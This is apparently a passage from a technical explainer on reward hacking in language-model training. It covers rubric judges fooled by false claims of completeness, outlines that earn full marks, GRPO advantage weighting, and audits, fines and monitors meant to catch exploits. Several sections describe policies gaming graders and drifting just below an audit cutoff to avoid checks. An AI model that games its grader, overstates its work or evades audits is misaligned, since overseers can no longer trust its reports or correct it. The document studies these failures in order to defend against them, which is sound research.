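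Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how far a model can exploit a judge's yes-or-no marks. They trained a small model to imitate a larger model's answers to science questions. The larger model had been given each question's rubric and told to maximize its score without mentioning the rubric. The researchers then trained the small model further with rubric scores as rewards, and its responses increasingly included claims that they were correct or complete.

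After 600 steps, an automated search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses, or 75.2%. In one case, the task was to write a derivation in statistical physics, and the response included claims that it covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although the passage the researchers quote only describes a derivation. A different model wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

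For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight sampled responses got full marks. On those prompts, the rubric scores could not train the model to produce answers with real content rather than answers that only claimed to have it.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. An automatic check of the quotations lowered it slightly further, to 0.404. The judge didn't regrade the unflagged responses, so the flagged ones account for the whole drop and lost about 0.57 points each on average. A flagged response can still contain a sound answer, but a loss this large means many did not deserve their original scores. The result doesn't show how much the stricter instructions would have lowered ordinary answers' scores.

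Another small model trained with the same kind of rubric rewards had very different results. It had first learned to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on text the small model wrote itself, instead of copying finished answers. After 600 steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

The researchers suspect that the larger model's finished answers contained claims of compliance, which the first small model copied and the rewards then reinforced. This fits the tilt formula, in which a response's probability after training depends on its probability before it.

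The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score. The small model began to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for this pattern flagged 42.6% of responses, though the search can also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

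The way rubrics combine yes-or-no marks helped both exploits. A partial derivation meets some criteria and fails others, but a false claim to meet every criterion can earn all the points if the judge believes it.

### Why pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing

A scorer can grade every answer accurately and still encourage bad behavior. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from admitting ignorance, so it should guess even when p is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular language model tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine graded answers this way, with no credit for "I don't know".

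A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs w points, answering earns p − (1 − p)w on average, which is positive only when p is greater than w/(1 + w). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set w/(1 + w) equal to t, which gives

w = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the 1-point penalty, a model that is 40% sure would lose 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by answering.

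Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the required confidence in each question's instructions. A model can't adjust its caution to a hidden threshold, and one that does well under a low threshold may do badly under a high one.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use another scale, on which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. Both scales make answering worthwhile at the same confidence, but they can affect training differently. With t at 90%, every reward on their scale is a tenth as large, which has the same effect in the tilt formula as making b ten times larger.

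Rewarding only right answers can encourage guessing during training as well as on tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training often makes models' confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problems. The tilt formula doesn't predict this, because wrong answers and "I don't know" both get a reward of 0, so the ratio between them on a given question would stay the same. But a model that can't tell which of its guesses are right may learn a general habit of answering, which every lucky guess reinforces.

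Damani and colleagues have the model state its confidence and add a *Brier score* to the reward, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.01 at 10% confidence. Over many questions, a model does best on this part of the reward by stating its true probability of being right. The researchers report that this improved accuracy and the reliability of stated confidence.

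Other developers have trained models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this amounts to choosing a single confidence threshold. The TruthRL method, for example, sets the penalty at 1 point, which corresponds to a 50% threshold. Developers who later want a more cautious model generally have to retrain it or use a different one.

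The right penalty doesn't guarantee that a model can judge how likely it is to answer correctly. Terven and colleagues trained a language model on trivia questions with several stated thresholds and found no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold.

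Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the new component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it again did better than the filter, but it lost more points for wrong answers than it gained for right ones, so never answering would have scored higher.

A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones may also respond to a high penalty by refusing to answer anything. Bottman and Oblomkov used a small model that got 70.1% of its attempted math problems right. If it were equally unsure of every answer, any penalty above 0.701/0.299, or 2.34 points, would make "I don't know" its best response to every problem.

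## Training against the average of a group of responses

Developers can also let the policy's own responses set the standard. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), they compare each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and the company DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1. Each round has four steps:

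1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64, but 8 or 16 will do.
2. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response a reward.
3. The training software subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the response's *advantage*.
4. The software makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

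Suppose four responses earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training reinforces the first two responses and discourages the others. An older method trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. The group mean replaces that prediction and takes much less computation.

### How far the mean acts as a cutoff

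The group mean acts as a cutoff because training reinforces responses that score above it and discourages those that score below it. According to *CoRPO* (2025), the method measures performance against other sampled responses, not absolute correctness. A poor response can therefore get a positive advantage if the others are worse.

Subtracting the mean preserves the size of the gap, which a grant panel's cutoff discards. The response at 0.6 gets three times as strong a push as the one at 0.5. There is also no jump at the mean, so a response just above it gains almost nothing over one just below. A cutoff of 6 gives an applicant a special reason to reach exactly 6, but GRPO creates no similar incentive for a policy to stop at the mean.

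The group mean also affects the goal of training less than a panel's cutoff affects its verdicts. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one and so can't all rise or fall together. The subtraction only makes the updates less noisy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this by replacing the group mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, training reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones. With a constant of 1, it penalized wrong answers and ignored correct ones. Both versions did about as well as standard GRPO on science questions.

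The group mean isn't quite a constant, since it includes each response's own reward. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that comparing each response with the mean of the others would only multiply every gap by J/(J − 1), where J is the size of the group. This wouldn't move any response from above the mean to below it, or the reverse.

### The weight of a pass and a fail

Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and a share p of the group passes. The group mean is then p. Each pass is 1 − p above the mean and each fail is p below it, so the variance is

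p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Dividing each gap by the square root of the variance gives the advantages:

weight of a pass = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

weight of a fail = −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these weights using the policy's true pass rate, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives them using the share of passes in the actual group. The table applies the weights to a group of eight responses.

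| Passes | Weight of each pass | Weight of each fail | Total weight of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None | 0 |

In a group of eight responses, a lone pass gets seven times the weight that each pass gets when seven responses pass. The passes and fails in a group always have equal total weight in opposite directions, and this total is largest when half the group passes.

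If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the group. Every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the software sets the advantages to zero, as *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) explains. A variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, discards such groups. If a policy passes 10% of the time, they make up 43% of groups of eight and 66% of groups of four.

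*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of the logged groups in one run with groups of four gave the policy no training signal. Giving every pass +1 and every fail −1 regardless of the rest of the group, which amounts to a fixed cutoff, raised the final result by 45.4 percentage points. With groups of eight, the fixed values led by only 85.8% to 81.7%, so the choice probably matters most when groups are small and training is short. That would reconcile the large gain with the finding that a constant works about as well as the mean.

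### What dividing by the spread adds

Rare passes would get extra weight even without the division. In a group of eight, a lone pass would have an advantage of 0.875, and each of seven passes would have 0.125, still a sevenfold difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes dropping the division, which gives the variant known as Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for very large groups, a small improvement in a prompt's pass rate p counts in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Without the division, the same improvement counts equally on every prompt.

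Dividing by the spread also removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose all eight responses fail, but one gets 0.01 for partial progress and the rest get 0. That response's advantage is again 2.65, as if it had solved the problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) warns that such small bonuses can dominate training when success is rare. Mroueh's version adds a small constant to the variance, but this limits the effect only if the constant isn't tiny compared with the spread of the bonuses.

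### A rare exploit on a hard prompt

An exploit gets the most weight on problems where honest responses fail. Suppose a policy can't solve a programming problem, but one response in 100 tricks the grader. A group of eight responses then has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one that does. Over 1,000 equally hard prompts, about 77 groups would contain the exploit. It would nearly always be the only passing response in its group, which would give it a weight of 2.65. The other 923 groups wouldn't change the policy, so they wouldn't counteract the exploit.

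On an easier prompt, the same trick might appear beside six honest passes and one fail. Its weight would then be only 0.38, or zero if the failing response had passed too. GRPO gives equal advantages to responses in a group with equal rewards, so it doesn't distinguish the trick from the honest passes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* about exploits that a lightweight check misses. They calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, so when k of n responses pass, an exploit among them has an advantage of √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)). With 16 responses, that is 3.75 if the exploit is the only pass and 0.97 if it is one of eight.

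They studied two tasks. In one, a model could define its own test function, which the grader then ran. In the other, it could change the target number in an arithmetic puzzle to match its answer. Without countermeasures, exploits grew to about a quarter of responses after 80 training steps on the first task and 32 on the second. These runs show that exploits can become common under GRPO, but they don't show how much of the growth came from the extra weight on hard prompts.

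One success in a group is enough to change the policy. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses the expected number of groups with at least one success to explain whether a training run teaches small models a useful but rare action. A second success in the same group added little. When the action was rare, a run learned it everywhere or not at all. The action was legitimate, but an exploit that passes would produce the same rewards. Runs that divided by the spread of rewards needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to discover the action.

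Small groups also limit the weight a rare pass can get. With a true pass rate of 1%, the formula gives a pass a weight of 9.95, but the most any response can get is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that finite groups underestimate the advantage of correct responses on hard prompts and overestimate it on easy enough ones.

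Some researchers want to use the extra weight on rare events. *Beyond Variance* (2026) pairs a hard prompt that the policy occasionally solves with an easy one that it occasionally gets wrong, so that the rare success and the rare failure both produce strong updates. This is a sensible way to learn from few prompts if the checks are reliable. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) warns that large updates on hard problems can reflect lucky answers, faulty shortcuts or quirks of the checker. In its experiments, the policy changed much more when hard problems received high reward than when easy or medium ones did.

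As an exploit spreads through a group of responses, each use gets less weight, but the total push toward the exploit can grow. If every passing response uses the exploit, the total rises from 2.65 with one use in a group of eight to 4 with four uses. Once all eight responses use it, the total is zero, so training stops reinforcing the exploit but doesn't discourage it either.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula for this when training subtracts the mean without dividing. If a group has n responses of two kinds, and the policy produces the first kind with probability h, the average push toward it is

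(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward of the first kind − average reward of the second)

An exploit that always passes displaces an honest method that passes 60% of the time, even though an honest pass and an exploit get the same advantage when they are in the same group. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unreliable checks and compares the process to natural selection. Accuracy rises as long as good answers get higher normalized scores on average than bad ones, so an imperfect check can still train the policy in the right direction.

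### How an exploit affects its rivals

An exploit can also make training discourage honest responses that it would otherwise reinforce. In the group with rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.45, so training reinforces the response that earned 0.5. If a fifth response uses an exploit to earn 1.0, the mean rises to 0.56, and training discourages the response that earned 0.5, although its reward hasn't changed.

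| Reward | Advantage without the exploit | Advantage with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (exploit) | None | 1.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.66 |
| 0.3 | −1.34 | −1.08 |

The best honest response stays above the mean but keeps only about an eighth of its advantage. The worst honest response gets a less negative advantage than before, because the exploit increases the spread that the software divides by.

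A decoy changes a grant panel's verdicts in a similar way by moving the mean, but a fixed cutoff solves that problem. In training, a fixed baseline wouldn't protect the honest responses over many groups, because it gives the same average update as the mean. With a baseline of 0, all five responses would get a positive push, but the exploit would get the largest. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the exploit's gain could still lower the probabilities of the honest responses.

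*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median, which a single extreme reward can't move far. In the group of five, the median is 0.5, so the response at 0.5 would be neither reinforced nor discouraged. The exploit could earn 100 instead of 1.0 without changing the median, though it would still get the strongest reinforcement. The method is meant to reduce noise in small groups, where one unusually high reward can flip the sign of several advantages. When the researchers deliberately flipped more signs during training, the model's final accuracy on a grade-school math test fell.

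An unreliable judge can also put a response on the wrong side of the mean. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how often this happens when the judge's errors are random. If the errors are as large as the real differences between responses, a response one standard deviation above the mean in a group of eight is scored below the mean about 14% of the time. For a response half a standard deviation above, this rises to about 30%. Random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but errors from a judge that overrates the same exploit every time do not.

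### A cutoff that matches its own result

The best fixed reward also depends on the policy's average. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed that the best reward between 0 and B is a cutoff. They also prove that the cutoff should equal the average true utility of the policy that the cutoff produces, where a response's utility is how much the user values it.

The proof asks what happens if the developers raise one response's reward slightly. Under the exponential tilt, its probability rises, and every other response loses probability in proportion to how likely it was. The effect on the policy's average utility is

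(probability of the response / b) × (utility of the response − average utility)

where b is again the strength of the KL penalty. If a response is better than average, raising its reward always helps, so it should get the full B. If it is worse than average, it should get 0. The average in this comparison is that of the trained policy, so the cutoff has to match the average it leads to.

Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, exactly one cutoff equals the average it produces. A cutoff is too low if the average it produces is above it, and too high if that average is below it. A computer can therefore find the right cutoff by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie, using a sample of the base policy's responses.

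Suppose three responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the base policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its average utility is 0.5. Suppose also that training multiplies the weight of every accepted response by 20 and then rescales the probabilities. A cutoff at 0.5 accepts the second and third responses, whose weights become 6 and 2, while the first keeps its weight of 0.6. The average utility is then (6 × 1 + 2 × 2)/8.6 = 1.16.

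The second response's score of 1 is now below the average of 1.16, so accepting it lowers the policy's average score. If only the third response passes, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 2, and the average is (0.3 × 1 + 2 × 2)/2.9 = 1.48. A cutoff of 1.48 also accepts only the third response, so the resulting average equals the cutoff.

| Utility of the response | Base policy | Cutoff at 0.5 | Cutoff at 1.48 |
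|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7% | 21% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% | 69% |
| Average utility | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

The higher cutoff gives the better average but makes the worst response three times as likely. If that response were dangerous instead of useless, the developers might prefer the lower cutoff. The theorem reflects this danger only if it is included in the utilities.

The best cutoff also depends on how far training can move the policy. If training multiplied the weight of accepted responses by only 2, accepting the second and third would give an average of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for accepting the third alone. In this example, the stricter cutoff is better only when the multiplier is above 6. With a smaller multiplier, the third response stays too rare to make up for rejecting the second.

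GRPO moves its point of comparison in a similar way. If it trained on the true utilities, it would at first reinforce the second response, which is above the base average of 0.5, and then discourage it once the policy's average passed 1. But GRPO's average changes during training, and its updates also depend on how far each response is from that average. The theorem concerns a single cutoff, set in advance, and a policy fully adapted to it through training. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest using their rewards with GRPO but leave testing this to future work.

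### Tests against caps and the base mean

In their steering experiments, Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried a soft cutoff at the average score of ten responses from the base policy. The table compares this cutoff with their own soft cutoff, raw scores and capped scores, for one model on one set of prompts. The first steering method, Controlled Decoding, trains a predictor of the final score. The second, ARGS, uses the reward model to score each possible next piece of text.

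| Reward used for steering | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw scores | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Capped scores | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Soft cutoff at the base mean | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Soft cutoff at the self-consistent value | 3.37 | 3.40 |

The cutoff at the base mean did better than raw or capped scores. Moving it to the self-consistent value added another 0.19 points with the first method and 0.10 with the second. With ARGS, the base-mean cutoff also made the text more repetitive, scoring 0.74 on a diversity measure, compared with 0.81 for the self-consistent cutoff. The ranking agrees with the theorem, but the experiments used soft cutoffs and approximate steering methods, so they don't test the theorem directly.

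### When the learned score is wrong

The theorem uses the user's true utility, while developers have only a reward model's estimate of it. Suppose a sixth of the useless responses in the example are exploits that the reward model overrates. The base policy now gives a probability of 0.5 to ordinary useless responses, 0.3 to responses worth 1, 0.1 to responses worth 2, and 0.1 to the exploits. The table shows the results if the reward model scores the exploits at 2.5 or at 4, with accepted responses again weighted 20 times.

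| Score of the exploits | Cutoff | Accepted scores | Average learned score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Base mean, 0.75 | 1, 2 and 2.5 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | Self-consistent, 1.94 | 2 and 2.5 | 1.94 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Base mean, 0.90 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Self-consistent, 2.93 | 4 only | 2.93 | 0.17 |

When the exploits score 2.5, the self-consistent cutoff gets a much higher score from the reward model but is slightly worse for the user. When they score 4, they raise the cutoff so far that even the best honest response fails. The user would then be better off with the base policy, whose average true utility is 0.5. Capping the reward can't prevent this, because the damage comes from where the false scores put the cutoff.

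Limiting the reward still helps by restricting how far the policy can move. When Wang, Lin and colleagues steered a model strongly with raw scores, the scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as unsteered ones in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Capping the reward at 2 for each piece of text prevented this decline in ratings.

They also tested two kinds of error. Adding random noise to the scores hardly affected their method, whose average went from 3.33 to 3.31 in one test and stayed at 3.40 in another. This is little evidence about exploits, because the noise didn't favor any particular kind of response. Using one reward model for steering and another for evaluation was a more informative test. The soft cutoff beat raw scores in all three pairings, which suggests that its gains didn't come only from exploiting one model's mistakes.

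The smallest gain was from −4.58 to −4.52, in a pairing where the two reward models disagreed on 40.3% of response pairs and chose the same best response for only 19.7% of prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the small gain to this disagreement. That is plausible, but the evaluating models use different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. Two reward models can also share a blind spot, and then neither would reveal the exploit.

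## Auditing a reward model during training

Rewards can rise during training because the responses are improving or because the policy has found an exploit. Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer but sometimes accepts wrong ones. At first it accepts half of a policy's answers, and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are right. Later it accepts 60%, but 40% of those are wrong, so only 36% of all answers are right. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 while the policy has become less accurate.

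### What verdicts alone can reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training on automatic pass-or-fail checks and proves that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one version of a run and some are wrong in another, but the checker gives the same verdicts in both. The policy then gets the same rewards and changes in the same way, so the prompts, responses, verdicts and the policy's internal parameters follow the same distribution in both versions. An alarm calculated from them is equally likely to go off whether or not the checker accepted any wrong answers.

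The same reasoning shows that no adjustment is guaranteed to fix the problem. If two kinds of answer both pass the cutoff, the record doesn't show which kind is right, so an adjustment meant to make wrong answers rarer could make right answers rarer instead.

The proof assumes that developers know nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts, but in practice they can also read the responses. In the rubric experiments, the researchers could find exploits by searching for claims of completeness because they already knew that claiming to have answered a question doesn't answer it.

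### Keeping a third grade

Jacob Cole shows in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that stretching scores away from a cutoff changes no pass/fail verdict, but adding a third grade can reveal the stretching. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 7 and 8, and the cutoff is 6. Doubling each score's distance from the cutoff changes the scores to 2, 4, 8 and 10, but the same two responses pass. If the judge also gives a middle grade to scores from 4.5 up to 6, the response that fell from 5 to 4 drops from the middle grade to the bottom one.

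If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share that passes shows only how many standard deviations the mean is above or below the cutoff. Stretching the scores around the cutoff doesn't change this distance. The share that passes a second cutoff gives a second distance. The difference between the two distances equals the gap between the cutoffs divided by the standard deviation, so an auditor can calculate the standard deviation and then the mean.

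Cole extends this argument to judges with several criteria. Each pass-or-fail criterion allows its scores to be stretched in a way the monitor can't detect, even if the monitor tracks how often every combination of verdicts occurs. Adding a third grade to a criterion makes that stretching detectable, and a fourth grade adds no further protection. Without the assumption that scores are normally distributed, changes within a grade can still go unnoticed.

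A pure stretch earns the policy no reward because it changes no verdict. Quality could still fall unnoticed, for example if passing responses slipped from 8 to just above 6.

To test the idea, Cole trained a small language model with GRPO on math problems from MATH, science problems from SciBench, and health questions from HealthBench. A larger model judged the responses. For math and science, it marked each of seven criteria as not met, partly met or fully met. Cole fitted a normal model to the grades of 8,192 early responses in each subject, then calculated what would happen if one criterion's scores were 1.5 times as far from the cutoff.

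Seven criteria in two subjects gave 14 stretches. All 14 affected the three-grade results but, as the theorem requires, none affected the pass-or-fail verdicts. With 1,024 responses, the number one training step produced, a statistical test would detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. These detection rates are upper limits for a real monitor, because the test uses the exact distributions, which a developer would have to estimate.

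The method also needs a judge that uses the middle grade and applies stable cutoffs. The judge gave the middle grade in about 17% of ratings overall, but only 7% on one criterion. Even after allowing for ordinary improvement, the estimated cutoffs drifted during training by about eight times the amount expected from sampling noise in math and more than five times in science.

To separate exploits from progress, a monitor also needs a model of progress. Cole assumes that ordinary improvement raises a single underlying quality, which lifts each criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion depends on it. In math and science, this predicted later grades better than assuming nothing had changed. On HealthBench it did worse, perhaps because progress on such varied questions affects different criteria separately. A departure from the expected pattern there would therefore be little evidence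 of an exploit.

No grading scale, however fine, can expose an exploit that produces the same distribution of scores as real improvement. A confident style would do this if it raised the scores on every criterion in the same proportions as real quality would. Cole used the math data to construct two policies whose predicted accuracy differed by 18.25 percentage points, although each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades was as likely under one policy as under the other.

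The stretches and the imitation were both constructed deliberately, and neither arose in ordinary training. Cole searched collections of real responses in four ways and found no exact case. In one search, choosing responses for their presentation also raised accuracy by 5.66 points. Ten runs designed to reward presentation and penalize soundness departed from the improvement pattern, so a monitor could have noticed them. The searches covered only a few policies, so they can't rule out an invisible exploit arising in training.

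### Random audits and fines

Developers can get around these limits by using outside information about quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) train small policies against reward models, then score some of the responses with two larger reward models and use the average as a trusted score. They put all the scores on a common scale, so subtracting the trusted score from the original reward model's score shows how much that model overrates a response.

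Without audits, 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score had no matching gain in the trusted score. The exploits depended on what each reward model favored. Policies trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in their answers to 97% to 100% of test questions. Two policies trained against another learned to leave 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer.

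The audit experiments used one pairing of policy and reward model. An unaudited response earned the reward model's score. An audited response earned the trusted score, minus a fine for each point of overrating above a set tolerance. The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product at 1. If a response was overrated by half a point more than the tolerance, an audit therefore led to a fine of 25 points at the 2% rate and 2.5 points at the 20% rate. Averaged over audited and unaudited responses, the fine was 0.5 points at both rates. In the simplest theory of deterrence, both would work equally well.

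The audits used the trusted score to help train the policy, so that score was no longer a neutral measure of the result. Two other language models therefore compared each final policy's responses with those of the policy before this training.

| Audits | Fine per point | Win rate over the starting policy | Share of reward gain without a trusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% | 41% |
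| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% at random | None | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Trusted score for every response | None | 75.7% | −26% |

Among the random audits with fines, each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The rare, severe audits halved the share of unsupported gains but hardly improved the responses. (The negative figure in the last row means that the trusted score rose more than the reward model's score.)

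A policy learns only from the fines its responses receive, whereas a person who knows the audit rate can respond to the average fine without being fined. Each training step used 512 responses, so about ten were audited at the 2% rate, and a few large fines could dominate the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits. Wang, Du and colleagues think this explains part of the difference.

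More frequent audits also put more trusted scores into training, which could improve responses even if the audits deterred nothing. At the 5% audit rate, audits without fines raised the win rate by 1.4 points and adding the fine raised it by another 2.9, so the fine seems to have mattered more at that rate. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison at 20%, where trusted scores made up four times as large a share of the rewards.

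### Staying below an audit cutoff

Wang, Du and colleagues also tried auditing the responses that looked most suspicious. They scored every response with a second reward model, built on a different base model, and audited the response if the first model scored it higher by more than a fixed amount. They set this cutoff to select 5% of the starting policy's responses. A policy could avoid an audit by keeping the gap between the two scores just below the cutoff.

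The researchers looked for this with a method related to the density test for exam scores. They found 3.7% more responses just below the cutoff than a smooth curve predicted. Under random audits, which have no cutoff to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it is at most preliminary evidence of avoidance. The share of responses audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, so the policy didn't evade audits on a large scale.

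Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any method except using the trusted score for every response, but they used more audits than planned. Per thousand audits, they raised the win rate about as much as random audits did. Their win rate was 2.3 points higher than that of random audits at the 5% rate, but the interval for this difference includes zero.

Two remedies that needed no trusted score produced worse responses than training without audits. Penalizing long responses reduced the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores reduced it to 61.4%. These results come from small models. The trusted score is also a learned judgment, although it agreed with the two comparison models on about 86% of test pairs.

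### What to pay a caught exploit

Under GRPO, correcting one reward also changes the group mean, and therefore the advantages of the other responses. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and one response in a group of four passes by using an exploit. The table shows each response's distance from the group mean, before any division by the spread.

| Reward for the exploit | Group mean | Exploit | Each of the three fails |
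|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not caught | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0, treated as a fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Scoring the exploit as an ordinary failure only cancels the push toward it, while a reward of −1 exactly reverses the push. Li and colleagues prove that if a pass earns a and a fail earns b, a reward of 2b − a exactly reverses the push whenever every pass in the group is an exploit that the audit catches. This holds with or without the division by the spread.

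The penalty matters most on hard prompts, where no honest response passes. If one of the three failed responses had instead passed honestly, scoring the exploit as a failure would have been enough to put it 0.25 below the mean.

Li and colleagues tested this on the programming task in which a policy can define its own test function. Training began from a policy that already used the exploit in about a quarter of its responses. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure earned 0.5, so the reversing reward was −2.5. To identify exploits among the audited responses, they used a stronger check, the problem's real tests. The table shows single runs of 40 steps, with 16 groups of 16 responses per step.

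| Groups audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last ten steps | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 53.4% | 0 |
| Eight random groups with a pass | 0.5 | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| Eight with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| Eight with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All with a pass | 0.5 | 3.1% | 5,161 |

Auditing every pass doesn't fully make up for a weak correction. In three further runs that treated every caught exploit as an ordinary failure, 1.4% to 21.1% of responses late in training were still exploits, compared with none when full audits were combined with the reversing reward.

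### Which groups to audit

An exploit that is the only pass in its group gets the largest advantage, so correcting it has the largest effect. In a group of 16, the reversing reward moves a lone exploit's advantage from 3.75 to −3.75, a change of 7.5 from one check. If eight exploits pass together, each check changes an exploit's advantage by only 1.9.

Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have checked a set share of all passes. They prove that, among rules that choose whole groups by pass count and use a fixed correction, this one leaves the least total advantage on exploits. The proof assumes that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of passes in a group rises. That assumption could fail if exploits were concentrated in groups where most responses pass.

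They compared this rule with two random ones on the programming task, running each three times with a budget to audit about a third of the passes. Late in training, at most 0.2% of responses were exploits under their rule, compared with 36% to 52% when they audited whole groups in random order and 46% to 56% when they audited single responses at random. Their rule also used about half as many checks, because the budget shrank as fewer exploits passed. On new problems, at most 0.3% of responses were exploits after training with their rule, compared with 49% to 62% after training with random group audits.

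Checking 20% of the passes eliminated nearly all exploits in both runs at that level, while checking 10% left the exploit rate at 40% and 45%. At 10%, the corrections couldn't outweigh the reinforcement of undetected exploits.

The outcome was often predictable before training. Li and colleagues added up the advantages that exploits would get from the starting policy under each design. A negative total implied that training would suppress the exploits. The sign correctly predicted the result in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance. The size of the total was less useful, since one rule had a more negative total than the low-pass rule but left more exploits.

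### Why random audits failed here

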